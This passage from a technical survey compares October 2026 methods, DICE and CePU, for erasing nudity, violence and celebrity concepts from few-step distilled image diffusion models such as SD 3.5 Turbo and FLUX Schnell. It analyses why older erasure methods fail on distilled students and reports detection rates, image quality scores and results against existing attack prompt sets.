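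Starting the student from random weights, as Lee and colleagues did with language models, would avoid inheriting the original weights, but for FLUX this would be closer to training a new model. An experiment that needs less compute would be to merge the module, fine-tune the student and its 12 teachers on the same harmless pictures, and compare how often each erased concept comes back.

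## October 2026: removing concepts from models already distilled to a few steps

FLUX.1 Schnell, the model in the multi-teacher experiments, is a few-step model, but most erasure methods were designed for models that take 20 to 50 steps. In October 2026, two groups tested how well those methods work on few-step models, and each introduced a new method. Ziv and Sharif call theirs DICE (Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure), and Patel and colleagues call theirs CePU (Consistency-enforced Preference-driven Unlearning).

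### Does distillation make a model less safe?

Ziv and Sharif compared two students with their teachers. Stability AI distilled the first student, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, using a discriminator as well as the teacher's outputs. Ziv and Sharif made the second, FLUX SCFM, themselves because the developer of FLUX.1 Schnell hasn't disclosed that model's teacher. They trained a LoRA module on FLUX.1 Dev so that one long sampling step would have the same effect as two shorter ones. Both students take four steps, while Large takes 28 and Dev takes 50.

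The researchers generated five images for each of 1,000 explicit prompts. NudeNet flagged 24.3 percent of images from Large and 32.3 percent from Turbo. For the FLUX pair, it flagged 25.6 percent from Dev and 32.8 percent from SCFM. Explicit training images probably did not cause the increase in the FLUX pair, because Ziv and Sharif filtered them out before distilling.

Guidance could be part of the cause. They ran Dev at a guidance scale of 3.5 and SCFM at 5, and stronger guidance makes a model follow an explicit prompt more closely. The number of steps also seems to matter. When they cut Dev from 50 steps to 16 without distillation, its rate rose from 25.6 to 28.1 percent. The same test on Large raised the rate only from 24.3 to 24.9 percent, which could be chance.

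The pattern doesn't hold for every model or every kind of content. On violent prompts, the detector Q16 flagged 62.3 percent of images from Large but only 56.4 percent from Turbo, its student. Patel and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion 1.5 and counted 291 exposed body parts on I2P before distillation and 290 after. But they found more nudity in a distilled version of DreamShaper, a popular variant of Stable Diffusion, than in the original. A developer therefore can't assume that a student is as safe as its teacher.

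### Old methods on new students

Ziv and Sharif applied four existing erasure methods to both pairs. EraseAnything, designed for flow-matching models, trains a LoRA module with ESD's loss and an extra loss on the network's attention. SPEED refines UCE and, like UCE, involves no fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of images NudeNet flagged and, in brackets, the share of the original rate that remained.

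| Method | SD 3.5 Large | SD 3.5 Turbo | FLUX Dev | FLUX SCFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 24.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| ESD | 8.2 (34%) | 15.0 (47%) | 5.7 (22%) | 8.4 (26%) |
| EraseAnything | 14.8 (61%) | 29.9 (93%) | 8.2 (32%) | 16.3 (50%) |
| UCE | 18.5 (76%) | 22.5 (70%) | 21.1 (82%) | 27.8 (85%) |
| SPEED | 22.4 (92%) | 28.9 (90%) | 22.8 (89%) | 30.8 (94%) |

Every method left more nudity in the student than in the teacher. Some of that difference existed before erasure, so the bracketed figures are a fairer test of whether concepts are harder to erase from students. By that measure, EraseAnything lost much of its effect on both students, and ESD lost some on Turbo. UCE and SPEED removed a slightly larger share of the nudity from Turbo than from Large. The difficulty therefore mostly affects methods that fine-tune the model, and Ziv and Sharif also looked for an explanation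 in those methods.

### Do speed and erasure conflict?

Ziv and Sharif found little evidence that training for speed and training for erasure change the weights in opposite directions. They began distilling Dev and Large with the SCFM method and regularly computed the gradient of ESD's loss on the same weights. A conflict would have made the cosine between this gradient and the distillation gradient clearly negative, but the averages were between −0.016 and 0.011, so the gradients were almost perpendicular.

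This rules out a direct conflict in that experiment, but the evidence is limited because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The test also covered only the first eighth of the distillation run and used the mildest of the distillation methods, whereas the erasure problem was worse for Turbo.

### Sensitivity to small changes

The second possibility is that few-step models are more fragile. Ziv and Sharif made small random changes δ to a noisy image z and measured how much the model's velocity prediction v moved in response:

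sensitivity = largest value of ‖v(z + δ) − v(z)‖ / ‖δ‖

They did the same with small changes to the weights. Turbo was 1.8 times as sensitive as Large to changes in the image and 2.3 times as sensitive to changes in the weights. Schnell was four to five times as sensitive as Dev to both, though Dev may not be Schnell's teacher. The few-step models were most sensitive at high noise, where the full-step models were least sensitive.

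A sensitive model is harder to edit because an update that removes nudity may also change everything else. Sensitivity may help explain the results for Turbo and Schnell, but it can't explain the result for SCFM. EraseAnything worked much less well on SCFM than on Dev, even though the two models were almost equally sensitive, with ratios of 1.01 and 1.07.

### A distorted concept direction

ESD's target depends on the concept direction, which is the difference between the model's predictions with the forget prompt and with an empty prompt. Ziv and Sharif's third explanation is that distillation distorts this difference.

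Turbo and Schnell sample without classifier-free guidance because distillation has already built its effect into their prompted predictions. In the toy example, the unconditional score at z = 2 was 0, and guidance of ω = 3 raised the forget score there from 1 to 3. A student with that guidance built in therefore has a concept direction three times as long as its teacher's, so ESD's target at η = 1 is −3 instead of −1.

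Ziv and Sharif added noise to real photographs and computed the concept direction for "nudity" in each model. Turbo's direction was 1.2 to 3.9 times as long as Large's, depending on the noise level, and the cosine between them averaged 0.30. Schnell's and Dev's directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.07. SCFM's direction was closer to Dev's, with a cosine of 0.64.

Built-in guidance accounts well for the extra length. Dev and SCFM take the guidance scale as an input, so the researchers could vary it. Raising it from 1 to 3.5 made Dev's concept direction 3.6 times as long, and the guidance formula predicts 3.5. Raising it from 1 to 5 made SCFM's concept direction 4.8 times as long, and the formula predicts 5.

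But guidance doesn't explain the change of direction. In the formula, it scales the difference between the two predictions without changing its direction. In the experiment, increasing Dev's guidance scale raised its cosine with Schnell only from 0.055 to 0.068.

The more likely cause is drift in the predictions themselves. Distillation trains the prompted prediction directly, while the unconditional prediction changes only because it shares the same weights. A small mismatch between them is enough to distort the concept direction, which is a small difference between two large vectors. In Dev at a guidance scale of 1, each prediction has a length of about 700 and the concept direction has a length of about 18, so a 3 percent shift in only one prediction is longer than the concept direction. Schnell may also differ from Dev because it had a different teacher.

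When Ziv and Sharif used EraseAnything at a guidance scale of 1, the share of flagged images after erasure rose from 8.2 to 13.8 percent for Dev and from 16.3 to 26.3 percent for SCFM. Erasing at that scale should have helped if the extra length of the concept direction were the main obstacle. The extra length may have been useful, since it also means a stronger push away from the concept. Alternatively, an edit learned at one guidance scale may not carry over to another, since both models still ran at their usual settings in the test. Ziv and Sharif seem right to describe their diagnosis as a set of properties that accompany failed erasure rather than a full causal account.

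### DICE

DICE applies to a finished few-step model and needs no access to its teacher. It makes a frozen copy of the few-step model and trains a LoRA module on the original with three losses:

loss = ESD loss + λ₁·attention loss + λ₂·preservation loss

The ESD loss is the usual one, with the frozen copy supplying the target. The attention loss comes from EraseAnything. In these networks, each part of the image divides its attention among all the words of the prompt and all the other parts of the image. The loss is the total attention on the forget concept's word, which training reduces. This gives the student a training signal for forgetting that doesn't depend on the distorted concept direction.

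The preservation loss keeps the student's velocity close to that of the frozen copy:

preservation loss = ‖v_θ(z, c) − v_frozen(z, c)‖²

EraseAnything instead uses the ordinary flow-matching loss, whose target is the noise minus the image. This target suits a full-step model but not a distilled one. In the toy example, let the replacement be N(0,1) and a = σ = 1. The ordinary loss is smallest when the model's clean-image estimate is the average, z/2. A one-step generator that returned z/2 would produce images that are too uniform, with a variance of 0.5 instead of 1. It should return z/√2 to reproduce N(0,1), so training a perfect one-step generator with the ordinary loss would make its images blurrier even before any erasure began. The preservation loss is zero at the start and grows only as the student moves away from the frozen copy.

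In the paper's equations, c is the forget prompt in all three losses, so none of them directly protects other prompts. The preservation loss then mainly weakens ESD's effect. At η = 1, ESD's target is 2u − p, where u is the unconditional prediction and p is the prediction for the forget prompt. The preservation loss's target is p. If the two losses have equal weight, the best compromise is the average of their targets, which is u. Apart from the attention loss, DICE would then have the same target as MiM-MU.

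DICE also changes the training images. ESD and *FlowErase-OPD* train on images the student has partly denoised. A few-step model takes such large steps that these images are mostly at high noise, and for a one-step model they are pure noise. That is where few-step models are most sensitive and the concept direction is most distorted. DICE has the frozen copy generate a finished picture of the forget concept and adds noise to it:

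z = (1 − σ)·image + σ·noise

DICE adds noise to finished pictures, as Concept Ablation and MiM-MU do. It draws the noise level σ evenly between 0 and 1, so training covers all noise levels equally, which is an extra reason to use this method for few-step models. A DICE run takes 100 updates, or about five minutes on one H100 graphics card.

### What DICE achieves

The table gives the percentage of images that NudeNet flagged and the HPSv2 score, which comes from a model trained to predict human preferences (multiplied by 100, higher is better). Each of the last two rows shows DICE with one part replaced.

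| | Turbo: flagged | Schnell: flagged | SCFM: flagged | Turbo: HPSv2 | Schnell: HPSv2 | SCFM: HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 32.3 | 23.5 | 32.8 | 28.7 | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| ESD | 15.0 | 17.9 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 28.0 | 27.8 |
| DICE | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 27.7 |
| DICE with partly denoised images | 2.7 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 27.9 | 26.5 |
| DICE with the flow-matching loss | 12.5 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 27.7 | 28.8 | 27.5 |

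After DICE, Turbo's rate was 3.2 percent, lower than the 8.2 percent its teacher had after ESD. The frozen copy did most to improve erasure on Turbo and Schnell, but made little difference on SCFM, the student most like its teacher. Adding noise to finished pictures mainly protected image quality. On Turbo and SCFM, training on partly denoised images removed more nudity but visibly damaged the pictures. Ziv and Sharif didn't test DICE without the attention loss, so that loss's contribution is unknown. They also didn't run DICE on the full-step teachers, which would have shown how much of the improvement is specific to few-step models.

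DICE does less well when measured with SD-Checker, the safety filter from earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. SD-Checker flagged 66.5 percent of Turbo's images before erasure and 43.1 percent after, a drop of 35 percent, compared with a 90 percent drop in NudeNet's count. SD-Checker measures an image's CLIP similarity to a list of unsafe concepts, so it may also flag suggestive pictures of clothed people, while NudeNet detects particular body parts. Without human ratings, it is hard to know which detector better matches what people would object to.

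DICE's lead also depends on the test prompts. On the I2P prompts, which are less explicit, ESD did slightly better than DICE on SCFM by both detectors and had a better FID (20.7 compared with 25.6). DICE kept a clear lead on the other two models, as measured by NudeNet. It also reduced the share of violent images more than the other methods did, from 56.4 to 22.2 percent on Turbo and from 59.7 to 31.7 percent on Schnell.

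Attacks often made the models generate the removed concept again. Ziv and Sharif used two attacks, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts target the text encoder. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which an attack produced nudity.

| Attack | Model | No erasure | ESD | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Turbo | 72.6 | 19.5 | 12.3 |
| Ring-A-Bell | Schnell | 84.7 | 70.4 | 31.9 |
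| Ring-A-Bell | SCFM | 83.8 | 41.5 | 22.4 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Turbo | 94.1 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Schnell | 87.9 | 75.8 | 45.5 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | SCFM | 90.9 | 54.5 | 50.0 |

DICE did best in every row, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against it on half of the SCFM prompts. The UnlearnDiffAtk percentages are consistent with sets of only 33 to 44 prompts. If the sets were that small, DICE beat ESD on SCFM by two prompts. Like the tests of SFD, these results show suppression.

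Ziv and Sharif also tried ReFlux, an attack that trains a LoRA module to bring the concept back. They say it didn't meaningfully raise the unsafe rate, but give no figures. They suspect it fails for the same reasons that older erasure methods fail on few-step models. If so, its failure is only weak evidence that the concept is gone, because an attack designed for few-step models might succeed. They didn't test whether ordinary fine-tuning on harmless pictures would bring the concept back.

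### CePU: learning from pairs of images

CePU adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two outputs over the other. For each forget prompt, the few-step model generates a picture that shows the concept. Patel and colleagues then add a moderate amount of noise and have the model denoise the picture under a neutral prompt, such as "a man" instead of "Brad Pitt". The result keeps the layout but loses the concept. Write x⁻ for the picture with the concept and x⁺ for the edited one. The loss is

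loss = −log sigmoid( β·[ Δ(x⁻) − Δ(x⁺) ] )

Here Δ is the student's error on a picture minus a frozen copy's error, both measured under the forget prompt. Training lowers the loss by raising the error on x⁻ and reducing it on x⁺. A larger β keeps the student closer to the frozen copy.

CePU therefore has no target score for the forget concept, unlike the methods descended from ESD. But like DICE's preservation loss, it has the difficulty of measuring error in a model that no longer works like an ordinary denoiser.

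Earlier versions of DPO for diffusion models use the error in the noise prediction. In an ordinary model this is equivalent to the error in the clean-image estimate:

‖x − x̂‖² = (σ²/a²)·‖ε − ε̂‖²

Patel and colleagues point out that some few-step models don't output x̂ itself. Latent consistency models (LCMs), for example, output a weighted sum of x̂ and the noisy image z, so the equivalence doesn't hold exactly for them. This matters little in practice, because LCMs normally give z almost no weight except when there is hardly any noise.

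Their other argument is stronger. A few-step model is meant to produce a finished image from any noise level, and neither kind of error measures this directly. In the toy example, a perfect one-step generator returns z/√2, although z/2 has a smaller average error. Rewarding low error can therefore damage the model's ability to generate images in a few steps.

CePU replaces this error with a consistency error. The researchers add the same noise to a picture at two neighbouring levels, giving z and a slightly less noisy z′, and compare the student's finished images:

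consistency error = ‖f_θ(z) − sg(f_θ(z′))‖²

where f_θ is the student's output and sg again means that training treats that term as fixed. A model that lands on the same image from both levels has zero error. In the DPO loss, training makes the student more consistent on pictures without the concept and less consistent on pictures with it.

The consistency error is only loosely linked mathematically to the original DPO reward. A student's total error is the sum of its changes between neighbouring noise levels, all the way down to the clean picture. Squaring that sum gives the square of each change plus products of different changes, and CePU drops the products to make training practical. Patel and colleagues give an example where this reverses which model ranks better. If the student's changes are 1 and −1 and the frozen copy's are 0 and 1, the student's total error is 0 and the frozen copy's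 is 1. But the student's squared changes add up to 2 and the frozen copy's to 1, so the student ranks worse under CePU. Patel and colleagues accept that the consistency error is a heuristic and rely on experiments to justify it.

The retain loss also uses the frozen copy, this time with the edited picture and the neutral prompt:

retain loss = ‖f_θ(z⁺, c⁺) − f_frozen(z′⁺, c⁺)‖²

Unlike DICE's preservation loss, this one covers prompts that don't name the concept. It still doesn't include other celebrities.

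### Results for CePU

Patel and colleagues removed two actors from a four-step version of DreamShaper. The table gives the percentage of images in which a celebrity detector recognized the removed actor, and the average percentage for four other celebrities.

| Method | Jolie | Others, after removing Jolie | Pitt | Others, after removing Pitt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 60.9 | 68.0 | 57.8 | 68.0 |
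| ESD-x | 0 | 20.3 | 0 | 21.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 0 | 13.3 | 0 | 11.7 |
| UCE | 0 | 26.2 | 0 | 26.6 |
| SafetyDPO | 0 | 32.8 | 1.6 | 46.9 |
| CePU | 0 | 55.1 | 0 | 58.6 |

The older methods removed the actors completely here but badly damaged other faces, while CePU kept most of the other celebrities recognizable. In Ziv and Sharif's tests, by contrast, the older methods often left much of the nudity in place. CePU did less well on another version of DreamShaper, where Jolie was still recognizable in 18.8 percent of its images. Each figure for a removed actor is based on only 64 images.

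The table lists SafetyDPO, an earlier preference method, at a β of 250 and CePU at 1,000. At a β of 250, CePU kept only 32.4 percent of other celebrities recognizable after removing Jolie, about the same as SafetyDPO. The methods differed at a higher β, where CePU still removed her completely but SafetyDPO did not. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the consistency error from that of CePU's retain loss.

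To test nudity removal, the researchers counted exposed body parts in images generated from I2P and five sets of attack prompts. CePU cut the count from 3,120 to 130 on DreamShaper, compared with 217 for SafetyDPO and 648 for ESD-u. On SD-Turbo, another few-step model, the count fell from 876 to 6 with CePU. As with *FlowErase-OPD*, the attack prompts came from existing collections, so searching for prompts that work against the erased models might reveal more failures.

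CePU also removed all ten object classes it was tested on, one at a time. Recognition of the other classes fell only slightly, from 62.2 to 60.9 percent on average. When it removed German shepherds, five similar breeds were still recognizable in 77.8 percent of images, compared with 79.0 percent before. Objects have no natural counterpart like "a man", so the researchers dropped x⁺ from the forgetting loss for this test.

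CePU's success on SD-Turbo, which wasn't trained for consistency, suggests that the method doesn't depend on the theory behind it. It may be enough to compute the loss on finished images and keep the model close to the frozen copy.

### Before or after distillation?

A developer who controls the whole process can erase the concept from the teacher before distillation or from the student afterwards. Ziv and Sharif tried both, and also trained an erasure LoRA module on the teacher and attached it to the student unchanged. They used EraseAnything for all three methods.

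None of the three made a student as safe as the erased teacher, but the transferred module came closest. This fits their diagnosis, because the module learns from the teacher's undistorted concept direction. It also shows that concepts can be removed from the student more effectively than EraseAnything removes them by training on the student directly. The transfer requires the teacher's weights and a student with the same architecture, so it can't be used on Schnell.

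Patel and colleagues found that erasing a concept before distillation worked about as well as erasing it afterwards. They first removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DUO, an earlier preference method, which cut the number of exposed body parts on I2P from 291 to 21, and the count was 20 after distillation. When they distilled first and then used CePU, it was 19. The two orders also gave almost identical CLIP scores.

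The two papers can both be right. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, distillation hardly changed the amount of nudity even without erasure, so there was little reason to expect it to bring back what DUO had removed. Distilling Dev into SCFM raised the rate by more than a quarter, and could also increase any nudity that remained after erasure. Distillation is also further training, which can reverse an erasure by itself. Neither paper isolates the effect of whether erasure comes before or after distillation, though. Patel and colleagues used a different erasure method for each route, and Ziv and Sharif tested erasure before distillation on only one model, because distilling Large again would have taken too much computing power.

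Erasing concepts after distillation takes less compute than erasing them before, because otherwise every new removal request would require another distillation. Patel and colleagues' distillation took about 24 hours on four A5000 graphics cards, while CePU took about 15 minutes on one, nearly 400 times less GPU time.

SFD combines distillation and concept removal. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, its full version ended with better results than its two-stage variant, which distills first. The best order may therefore depend on whether the developer needs to distill the model anyway.

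### Was DICE the first?

Ziv and Sharif describe DICE as, to their knowledge, the first concept-erasure method tailored to few-step models. That claim is too broad, because Chen and colleagues combined forgetting with one-step distillation in 2024 in SFD, which they called the first instance of accelerated forgetting for diffusion models. SFD's two-stage variant starts from a finished one-step generator, as DICE starts from a finished few-step model, but Ziv and Sharif don't cite SFD.

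Others had also erased concepts from Schnell. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, compare only finished images. If F(n, c) is the image that the full sampler makes from starting noise n and prompt c, their loss is

loss = ‖F_θ(n, c_f) − F_frozen(n, ∅)‖² + β·‖F_θ(n, c_k) − F_frozen(n, c_k)‖²

Training learns which neurons to switch off instead of adjusting the weights. The goal is for the forget prompt to give the image that the frozen model makes from the same noise with an empty prompt, and for retained prompts to give the same images as before. Gradients flow back through every sampling step, which takes less computation when there are only a few steps.

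On ordinary prompts for nudity, this reduced the detection rate from 64 to 4 percent, while ESD reduced it to 22 percent. On three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts, the rate fell from around 80 percent to between 12 and 19 percent. Small objects such as guns and knives were harder to remove, and a detector still found them in 43 percent of images. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for flow-matching models in general and chose Schnell partly because they had limited computing power, so the method isn't tailored to few-step models in DICE's sense. But it avoids one of the problems that Ziv and Sharif describe, because it never uses the concept direction at individual steps.

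DICE's claim is easier to defend in a narrower form. DICE needs only the few-step model, and it adapts both the training images and the preservation loss to how that model was distilled. SFD, even in its two-stage variant, needs the original diffusion model to supply scores throughout training. DICE can therefore be used on Schnell, where SFD would require a teacher that nobody outside the company can identify.
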